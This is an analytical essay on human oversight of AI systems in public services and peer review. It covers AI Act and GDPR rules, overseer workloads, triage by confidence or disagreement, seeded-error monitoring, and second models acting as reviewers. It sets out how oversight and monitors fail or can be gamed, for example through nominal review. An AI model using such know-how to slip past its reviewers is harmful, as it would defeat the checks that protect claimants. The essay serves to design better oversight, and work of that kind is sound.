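The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. (Some accounts, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still give the old date.) The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

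- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

Public authorities can have longer, until 2 August 2030, if a system for their use is already on the market when the Annex III rules start and nobody significantly changes its design. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* gives the same date. A benefits office that installs such a tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 apply.

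Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so a standard on oversight could fill in much of what Article 14 leaves open. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough; now they have to take measures to support that understanding. The specific requirement to train overseers of high-risk systems remains.

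### One overseer and 400 digests a day

In a hypothetical benefits office in an EU country, after the rules have taken effect, a model writes a one-page summary of each of the 400 claims it handles a day and recommends approving or refusing each one. One overseer must sign off on every recommendation before the office sends the decision letter. She can open any file and change any result.

| What the articles require | What the office has | Does it comply? |
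|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits and how to interpret its output | The provider's course and manual | Probably |
| Awareness of automation bias | A training module and a reminder on the screen | Probably |
| Power to override and stop the system | Two buttons and written authority to use them | Yes |
| Competence, training and authority | An experienced case handler with a certificate | Yes |
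| Necessary support | A help desk, but no colleague to share the work | Open to argument |

A working day of seven and a half hours gives her 67.5 seconds per digest, without breaks. Suppose that 5% of the digests, or 20 a day, contain a mistake that changes the outcome, and that reading a full file takes 15 minutes. She could divide her time in two ways:

skim all 400 and notice 20% of the mistakes: 20 × 0.20 = 4 caught, 16 missed

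read 30 files chosen at random, notice 90% of their mistakes and sign the rest unread: 20 × (30 ÷ 400) × 0.90 = 1.35 caught, about 19 missed

The detection rates are invented, but more training alone wouldn't solve the problem. Reading every file would take 100 hours a day, which would require 14 overseers.

Neither article sets a maximum number of cases per overseer or a minimum detection rate, or requires the office to measure how many mistakes she catches. A claimant's lawyer could still argue that the arrangement is unlawful, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and in proportion to the risk, and "necessary support" can reasonably include time. A court might well agree that 67.5 seconds is too little for a decision about someone's income. But there would still be no figure for the office to plan by or for the overseer to show her manager.

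The provider's instructions could limit each overseer to 60 digests a day. Article 26 would then require the office to follow that limit, and the office would need seven overseers. But a provider has little commercial reason to set such a limit, because a competitor could leave it out and look cheaper.

Inspectors would also find the overseer's work hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover effective oversight. An inspector can quickly check that the stop button works, but not whether the overseer stays alert throughout the day. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider does the first assessment itself.

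Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to organisations. An experiment in the same paper shows how much those choices can matter. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic under eight reasonable set-ups, and flagged any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review. The set-ups were about equally accurate (68% to 70%), but the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

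With those shares, the overseer in the benefits office would see either 4 or 164 of the day's digests. Either way, the office could truthfully claim that a person reviews every uncertain result. In the set-up with the fewest flags, the program may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, so a technical fault could partly explain the low figure. An office that never compared set-ups wouldn't notice this fault.

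### Decisions made solely by machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already limits what the office can leave to a model before 2027. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The right doesn't depend on the AI Act's high-risk list, so it can also cover a summary tool that is exempt under that Act.

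Article 22 could give organisations a reason to add a person who only signs off on decisions. If any signature counted as human involvement, one click would take a decision outside the article and remove its protections. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines that the Commission still cites, which say that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The overseer of the 400 digests has the authority and competence, but she can't consider all the relevant data in the 67.5 seconds she has for each digest.

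The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22, put a similar test into statute. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so they could either approve or rule out 67.5-second reviews.

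In the EU, a decision that fails the test because its review was only nominal is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, organisations may now make most solely automated decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims contain.

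### How a court recognised nominal review

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that human involvement in its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was much more than symbolic. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court disagreed because Uber hadn't adequately explained what the employees did or how qualified they were, and hadn't shown that anyone had spoken to the drivers first.

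Having a review team was therefore not enough, and Uber had to prove that the team's work had substance. The benefits office would face the same problem. If its logs recorded when the overseer opened and approved each digest, a judge could see that she typically took 40 seconds and opened ten of the day's 400 files.

A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice later that year may make the office's position even harder. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A claimant could argue that a recommendation is also an automated decision if the overseer almost always follows it.

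### Green's objection to oversight policies

Courts can expose a sham review, but even a conscientious review may fail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that most people can't judge algorithmic advice as well as these policies assume. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful. The paper draws on experiments in which people had trouble telling good algorithmic advice from bad, following some wrong recommendations and overriding some correct ones.

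The second half of the argument, in the version published in 2022, is that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial tool, because the public assumes that someone will catch the mistakes. If nobody does, the agency and the vendor can blame the person assigned to catch them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

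Green wants institutions to carry the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

For the benefits office, the first stage could be a trial at full workload with 40 seeded errors. If the overseer found eight, the office would know before the launch that she misses four in five errors. It could then hire more people, narrow the model's task or abandon the project. The AI Act currently allows the office to launch without measuring how many errors she misses.

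The proposal also has weaknesses. Evidence gathered before launch goes out of date because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, providers keep changing their models after release. Small councils may be unable to run good trials, and a public hearing can become as much of a formality as a signature. An agency would have to repeat the tests after major updates, and someone independent would have to check the tests.

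### The case for keeping the duty

Green doesn't recommend simply removing people from these decisions, and some evidence suggests that they can be useful. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect saw a computer-generated risk score for each family. A software fault made some scores wrong, and researchers found that staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could also see the details of the report and the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting the score.

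The clinicians in Nairobi also responded to far more alerts once they had faster software and coaching. People often fail to oversee algorithms under the conditions institutions give them, but institutions can change some of those conditions, so it is too strong to say that people can't do it.

A trial before launch also can't help a claimant whose digest is wrong. She needs someone who can listen to her, open the file and change the result, and Articles 14 and 26 require the system and the office to make that possible. If the office had no duty to support its overseers, one who asked for more time could rely only on a manager's goodwill. The law should keep this duty and add the first stage of Green's proposal, so that an office has to show what its overseers catch at their actual workload.

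### Who is blamed when review fails

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place duties on providers and deployers, so an employee who misses an error while overseeing a system doesn't personally breach them. In practice, the overseer is more exposed than this suggests, because her name is on 400 approvals a day and her employer can still discipline her. Yorke notes that each EU country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, so some benefits offices may face little financial risk themselves.

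Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider, which designs the screen, has the explicit duty concerning automation bias. The deployer sets the workload, which the Act covers only through its general wording about support.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that powerful AI developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm, and it calls for an AI bill and a new regulator to enforce this.

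The committee's summary concerns developers and deployers, but its principle extends easily to individual reviewers. The provider can improve the model and the office can hire more staff, while the overseer controls only how she spends the 67.5 seconds she has for each digest. It would be fair to hold her responsible for ignoring an obvious contradiction in a file she had time to read. But whoever decided that one person could check 400 digests a day is responsible for the 16 mistakes she misses on an average day.

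To defend herself, she would need a record of that decision and of her daily caseload. The logs that Article 26 requires might help, but the office may delete them after six months, and a claimant's appeal can take longer than that.

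## Proposals for matching the volume of output to what people can review

An office can work out how much careful review its staff can do before it switches a model on. If the model produces V outputs a day and N reviewers can each check k of them carefully, then:

review rate ≤ N × k ÷ V

errors caught = errors made × review rate × detection rate

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs a day and 5% of them are wrong. Five reviewers each work seven and a half hours a day and check 36 outputs, spending 12.5 minutes on each. They notice 60% of the errors in what they read.

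review rate = 5 × 36 ÷ 1,000 = 18%

errors caught = 50 × 0.18 × 0.60 = 5.4

The reviewers catch 5.4 of the 50 errors each day, and the other 44.6 get through. If the volume of output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, they still catch 5.4 errors a day, but out of 100. Reading everything at the same pace would take 28 reviewers.

The second formula assumes that reviewers pick outputs at random. If triage puts 60% of the errors into the 180 outputs they read, the same five people catch more than three times as many in the same hours:

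50 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 18

### What happens when reviewers hurry

A manager could instead tell the five reviewers to check all 1,000 outputs. Each reviewer would have 200 a day, with two minutes and 15 seconds for each output. The result depends on how far the detection rate falls.

| Detection rate when hurrying | Errors caught out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 36% | 18, as many as with triage |
| 20% | 10 |
| 10.8% | 5.4, as many as with careful reading of a random 18% |
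| 5% | 2.5 |

If detection falls in proportion to the time spent, it drops to 10.8% and hurrying makes no difference. Hurrying can even help when the outputs are short, because a reviewer may need only 20 seconds to compare a label with a two-line answer. With long files, the reviewer may stop opening the source, and then she will miss nearly every omission. In all these cases, the office can truthfully report that a person checked every output.

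Hurrying can also make reviewers more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. This may be because approving takes less work than justifying a refusal.

Four proposals try to do better than hurrying, and each changes a different part of the calculation.

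| Proposal | What it changes | Evidence from people who review |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The share of errors that reviewers see | Warnings on doubtful answers helped doctors in a trial, but routing by confidence score has only been simulated |
| Workload limits and monitoring | The detection rate | Feedback and coaching helped in Kenyan clinics, but a maximum load is only a recommendation so far |
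| Limits on intake | V, the number of items to review | Scientific conferences now use them, without a comparison group |
| A second model as first reviewer | How many errors are left for people to find | Scientists have rated AI reviews, but limits on when a model may overrule have been tested only between models |

### Triage by risk or doubt

Triage by risk sends reviewers the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and having people review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or low-confidence. The report is about AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, but a benefits office could apply the same idea to its digests by sending every proposed refusal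 to a reviewer. That rule doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability, but it may not reduce the work enough. If 400 of the 1,000 outputs are refusals, five careful reviewers still can't read even half of them.

Triage by doubt tries to find the outputs most likely to be wrong. It needs a signal that tracks errors, and CAT's token probabilities turned out not to. Confidence scores worked better in the standard set-up of Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, where they flagged 36.0% of the 1,200 topic labels. The labels matched the human coding on 69.6% of all questions and on 83.6% of the unflagged ones, so we can work out where the errors were:

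errors in all 1,200 labels: 30.4%, or about 365

errors in the 768 unflagged labels: 16.4%, or about 126

errors in the 432 flagged labels: about 239, or 65% of the total

Reviewers who read the flagged 36% would therefore see 65% of the errors, nearly twice as many as in a random sample of the same size. That is useful, but much less so than in the office example, where 18% of the outputs held 60% of the errors. With Yorke's ratio, the five reviewers would catch about 10 errors a day instead of 18.

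The set-up in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering had the fewest flags. Only 11 questions were flagged, so reviewers would see at most 3% of the errors. An office could keep the workload steady by sending reviewers the 180 lowest-scoring outputs each day instead of every output below a fixed threshold. But if the scores are uninformative, those 180 outputs will be more or less random.

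Reviewers could also use disagreement between labels to choose which answers to read. Yorke's eight set-ups gave different labels to 291 of 1,199 questions. Those questions contained about 174 of the standard set-up's errors, so reading 24% of the questions would expose 48% of the errors. When the same set-up was run five times, only 65 labels changed, so reviewers who read those would see at most 18% of the errors. If the Department for Transport uses disagreement between CAT's runs to choose answers for experts, it should therefore vary the prompt as well.

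The other 191 errors were on questions where all eight set-ups agreed with one another but not with the human coders, so comparing the set-ups would not have flagged any of them for review. Some of these errors may be the coders' mistakes, since many questions touch on several topics.

Triage by category can fail in the same way. The human coders filed 60 of the questions under Public Lands. The eight set-ups gave those questions 480 labels in total, of which 440 were for other topics, most often International Affairs. An official who knew that the model was weak on Public Lands and checked everything it had put there would see hardly any of the questions it had misfiled.

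An office that uses triage should therefore spend some of its reviews on a random sample of the outputs that triage passed. In the office example, about 20 errors a day remain among some 820 unflagged outputs. If reviewers use 30 of their 180 daily checks on a random sample of these, they will notice about nine errors in a month of 20 working days. If triage stopped working completely, they would notice about 18. That difference is enough to alert the office to a problem, although it takes a few weeks to appear and the sampling corrects very few errors directly.

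Yorke's routing was hypothetical, and no reviewers read the flagged labels. The trial in which doctors saw a traffic light beside each of ChatGPT's recommendations is closer to a real test of triage. But those doctors could still see every recommendation, whereas in true triage nobody looks at the ones marked green.

### Workload limits and monitoring

The benefits office in the last section gave its overseer 400 digests and expected her to review them all that day. Reid and colleagues propose that the organisation instead set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the queue exceeded that load, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority work or wait for more reviewers.

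Naito suggests using the organisation's own records to find how much people can review. Managers would plot each day's workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, then keep the load safely below the point where errors start to rise. This should work where mistakes are later discovered, as they may be when a claimant appeals. It would work badly for asylum summaries or consultation reports, where an omission may never be discovered and careless reviewing would therefore not show up in the records.

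A limit doesn't add reviewing capacity. If the five reviewers stop at 36 outputs each a day and nothing can take effect until someone has read it, the queue grows by 820 outputs a day. After 20 working days it holds 16,400, or 91 days' work. The office would have to combine the limit with triage, more staff or a smaller intake. The limit does make the shortage visible to managers. Without one, reviewers absorb the extra work by reading less of each output, and the office's figures don't show the shortage.

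Reid and colleagues also want organisations to track how long reviewers spend on each item, how many items they approve per hour, how long items have been waiting, and how often reviewers override the system or pass a case on. Very short review times are a good warning sign. Long review times are weak evidence of careful review, because a file can sit open while the reviewer does something else, and reviewers will quickly learn that this works if managers set a minimum time.

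Override rates are harder still to interpret. A reviewer in the office example overrides about one output a day:

36 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 1.08

Now suppose that an update makes the model wrong twice as often, and that the reviewer has become half as attentive:

36 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 1.08

The office would see no change, although the number of errors getting past this reviewer has risen from 0.7 a day to 2.5.

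Seeded errors can distinguish the two situations because the office knows how many there are. If each of the five reviewers gets two a day for 20 working days, the team receives 200. If they catch 120, the estimated detection rate is 60%, plus or minus 7 percentage points. For one reviewer with 40 seeded errors, the margin is 15 points, so a month of team results can show whether the arrangement works, but individual results are a poor basis for ranking employees. The seeded errors take up about 6% of the reviewers' time, and the software must remove each one before anyone acts on it.

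The measured rate may be too high because people tend to look harder when mistakes are common. Each reviewer in the example sees 1.8 real errors a day, and adding two seeds more than doubles that number. Spreading fewer seeds over several months would reduce this effect. The seeds also need to resemble the model's real mistakes, including omissions, since an obvious error, such as a summary that gives a claimant's birth year as 1891, tests reviewers very little.

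Reid and colleagues describe a good way to get realistic cases. Someone with plenty of time works out the correct results for a set of past outputs, and the organisation compares these with what reviewers catch in the same material at their normal workload. If reviewers found 90% of the errors with unlimited time and 60% on an ordinary day, a lighter load could help. If they found 60% both times, the organisation would do better to change what reviewers see or how it trains them.

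Another recommendation is that people make some decisions themselves. This would preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected monitors to lose. It would also take relatively little time, since one reviewer working without the model one day a week would use 4% of the team's hours.

These are all recommendations, and the Australian report describes no trial of them with reviewers. The closest evidence is from Penda Health, where ignored alerts fell after coaching and feedback. Penda didn't limit anyone's caseload, so this supports monitoring with feedback much more than it supports a maximum load.

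### Limits on intake

Naito argues that these measures only buy time if the amount of material keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* deals with institutions that must review whatever outsiders send them, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Their load is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs (L), and it has to stay within the reviewers' available time (C):

V × L ≤ C

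AI can make the load grow by a percentage each year, whereas hiring tends to add a similar number of people each year. The load then overtakes the capacity sooner or later. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff delays that moment by:

ln(2) ÷ ln(1.3) = 2.6 years

Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays overload by only 11.4 years. Naito concludes that institutions need to slow the growth in load. This is right in the long run, but it may not help a manager who has to choose today between adding staff and slowing growth. An office that currently uses half its capacity will be overloaded in 2.6 years. Doubling its staff would extend that to 5.3 years, and halving the growth rate from 30% to 15% would extend it to 5.0 years.

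Some institutions can also add reviewers faster than Naito assumes. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, while the committee that reviews them tripled to 28,000 members. A conference can recruit reviewers from its own authors (AAAI had 75,000), but a patent office or benefits agency can't ask applicants to examine one another's applications. Many of the new reviewers may also be inexperienced, since Verma notes that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, unpaid.

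Naito's argument applies only under four conditions:

- Errors can do severe or irreversible harm.
- No mechanical check can establish whether a submission is correct.
- A human reviewer or the organisation answers for the errors.
- Anyone can submit, so the volume can outgrow the reviewers.

Doctors using a diagnostic tool do not meet the last condition, because the hospital controls their caseload. A public consultation is open to anyone, but limiting responses would defeat its purpose. Community Notes is a better fit, and X already limits how many notes AI writers can submit.

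### How Flow-by-Flow would work

The proposed system never judges whether a submission is any good. An AI judge could make mistakes of its own, and a human judge would use up the time that the limit is supposed to protect. Instead, software counts features that make a submission slow to review. For a patent application, these could be its length, its claims (the separate statements of what the inventor wants to protect) and its references. The software divides each count by the median for past applications, treats anything below the median as 1, and multiplies the results:

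twice the median on all three: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

ten times the median length, few claims and few references: 10 × 1 × 1 = 10

Ordinary applications from people within their allowance go straight into the queue. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, say a combined 100 a week, and carry over unfinished work. Anyone who exceeds the allowance or sends an unusually heavy application must first spend time waiting. In Naito's illustration, the applicant waits at an office that checks identity documents. With a base of two hours, an application at eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. The proposal uses waiting time instead of a fee because a fee high enough to deter a large company would shut out most individuals.

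Naito includes the waiting room only to prove that a burden of this kind is possible, and doesn't recommend it. The waiting room would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. It also wouldn't deter anyone with enough at stake. If an application is worth $10,000 to a company that pays someone $30 an hour to wait, the wait would have to exceed 333 hours to deter the company.

The counting rules could also become less effective as applicants adapt to them. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Language models make it easy to rewrite claims in this way. In Naito's simulations, overload came a median of three years later with the full system than with added reviewers alone, but most simulated institutions lost this advantage if applicants learned to get around the score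 within about six years. The simulations rest on assumed growth rates, and no institution has tried the system.

### What conferences have tried

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is running a simpler experiment. The organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. They limited each author to five papers. In early November 2026, STOC's website listed 1,665 submissions, about 17 for each of the 99 committee members.

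The limit didn't keep submissions near their previous level. It may have prevented some, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how many. A limit per author restrains only the most prolific authors, so submissions can still rise as the number of authors grows. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, set its 2027 limit at 20 papers per author, which fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before.

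ICLR's second rule, which affects more people, lets each author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the previous year's submissions had no qualified author, and those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers with a committee member among the authors. If authors exceed either of ICLR's limits, it rejects the excess papers at random. The organisers admit that the second rule can hurt good researchers from other fields and gives qualified reviewers a reason to lend their names to papers they didn't work on. By STOC's count, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000, though the 60,000 may include papers over the limits.

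STOC also requires authors to spend time on each submission, which is close to what Naito proposes. Its *Author Video Instructions* require a visible human author to explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, and a paper without one by 16 November counted as withdrawn. Submitting five papers therefore takes about two hours of talking, plus the time needed to understand them. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, so these needn't add to their work, but reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. That lets them quickly turn down authors who can't explain their own results, but it could also count against a good researcher who is nervous on camera or speaks English badly.

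ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) is the most direct attempt to match intake to capacity. The service, which reviews papers for language technology conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. From October, each paper must come with a qualified person who will review or help run the process, and papers without one enter a lottery for any spare places. In the formula, N now rises with V. If each paper needs three reviews and brings someone who does three, the service can keep up at any size. However, those people may not review carefully, because they are there to get their own papers considered.

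### When the submissions come from the public

Public bodies have begun to see similar surges. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. An agency that handles benefit claims or complaints would find it hard to copy the conferences' response, because a limit of five complaints per person doesn't reduce the volume if 10,000 people send one each. Many of those complaints may also be justified and come from people who previously couldn't put their case in writing.

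Naito replies that a right to submit isn't a right to immediate processing, and the design would protect each application's legal filing date. This is reasonable for a patent, but the delay itself harms someone who has no income and needs to pay rent, even if their filing date is protected.

Such an agency would do better to cut the time spent on each submission than to limit how many it accepts. A form with fields for what happened, when, and what the person wants could replace ten pages of AI prose. If this halved the reading time, the same staff could handle twice as many complaints. People with unusual cases would still need space to explain them, but caseworkers could read these explanations only when the short answers didn't settle the matter.

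### A second model as first reviewer

Models can review faster than any committee can. Wagstaff, Taylor and Jenkins report that AAAI took less than a day to give each of 22,977 papers an AI review, labelled as such. Authors and committee members surveyed said they found the reviews useful, but readers can find a review useful without knowing what it missed.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected the original human reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* and related journals, and had three models review the same manuscripts as first submitted. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms.

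| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers but raised more worthwhile points. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit and may have padded their reviews with minor points. About a quarter of the models' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

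The results also suggest that several AI reviewers are worth less than their number. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two different models on the same paper, 21.0% of the pairs made the same point. For two human reviewers, the figure was 3.1%. One model raised 26.9% of the points in the human reviews on average, and three models together raised 46.3%. If each model had found its points independently of the others, three would have raised:

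1 − (1 − 0.269)³ = 61%

So the three models covered about as much as two independent models would have. This is likely partly because the models missed some of the same points, and partly because some human points were so specific that hardly any second reviewer, human or AI, would have thought of them.

Shared blind spots limit how much adding models can help. Suppose there are 100 errors and each model catches 60. If the models' misses are unrelated, each added model should catch about 60% of the errors the others missed. But if every model misses the same 20 errors, perhaps because they all learned from similar text, and each catches three quarters of the other 80, then no number of models will catch more than 80.

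| Number of models | Errors caught if misses are unrelated | Errors caught if 20 are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 84 | 75 |
| 3 | 94 | 79 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 |

If the models share blind spots, a fourth model would catch about one error beyond the 79 caught by the first three. A person who notices 60% of errors, and whose misses are independent of the models', would catch about 13 of the remaining 21.

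A checking model can relieve reviewers of some of their work, although Naito objects that it can't because the model's checking must itself be checked. An office can measure how often the model misses errors by having people review a sample of what it passed, which takes far less time than reviewing everything. The office has to keep doing this, and it should look especially at cases where all its models agree.

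The models in the *Nature* study may be more useful for showing reviewers where to look. Together they criticised the same part of the paper for 83.0% of the human reviewers' points, but made the same criticism for only 46.3%. A person who started with the passages the models picked out would mostly be looking in the right places and could judge for themselves what was wrong there. Reviewers would still have to ignore some bad advice, because the scientists found that the models often misunderstood the methods of a specialised field, lost track of long supplementary files or made too much of minor flaws.

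### Keeping the human review human

A human check after an AI one adds most if the person works independently, but organisers can't assume that reviewers will. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. One policy banned reviewers from using language models and the other allowed limited help, and the organisers randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers to a policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to using one in ways it didn't allow.

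The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. This may mean that the models did little harm, but so many people broke the rules that the two groups probably differed less in practice than their policies did. The survey result is more worrying for an office that relies on reviewers to catch what a model missed, because some of them may be pasting the file into another model, or even the same one.

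### When a model may overrule another

A reviewing model can also introduce errors into correct work, as doctors sometimes do. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested a way to limit these errors. The task was to choose from seven policies by finding those that satisfied a rule protecting one party, then picking the one that was best for everyone. A second model reviewed each proposed choice.

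When the reviewing model could overrule freely, it replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Both models that Ali tested did this. Under what Ali calls an evidence gate, the reviewer could change a proposal only by showing that it broke the protective rule and that the replacement didn't. Ordinary software checked the figures. With the gate, the reviewers lost no correct proposals and could still repair most of those that broke the rule.

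The gate also blocks improvements to proposals that obey the rule but aren't the best available. In a second task, choosing a set of public projects, the gate reduced the share of such proposals that ended up at the best answer by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other. A gate therefore makes most sense where the first model is usually right, or where breaking the rule is much worse than missing the best option.

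A benefits office could let a second model change a digest only if the model quoted a passage from the claimant's file that the digest contradicted or left out. Software can confirm that the passage is in the file. A person would have to decide whether it matters, since that is harder to automate, but reading one quoted paragraph takes seconds, compared with 15 minutes to search the whole file.

Ali tested two small open models, far weaker than the best current ones, and no people took part, so the exact rates won't carry over to a real office. Ali also let the model reviewers keep a proposal, replace it, or escalate it if they couldn't verify the comparison. One model kept all 48 correct proposals, the other replaced all 48, and neither escalated any case in 288 reviews. This test is worth repeating with better models. An office that expects its first reviewer to pass doubtful cases to a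 person should add some known doubtful cases to the queue and count how many reach that person.
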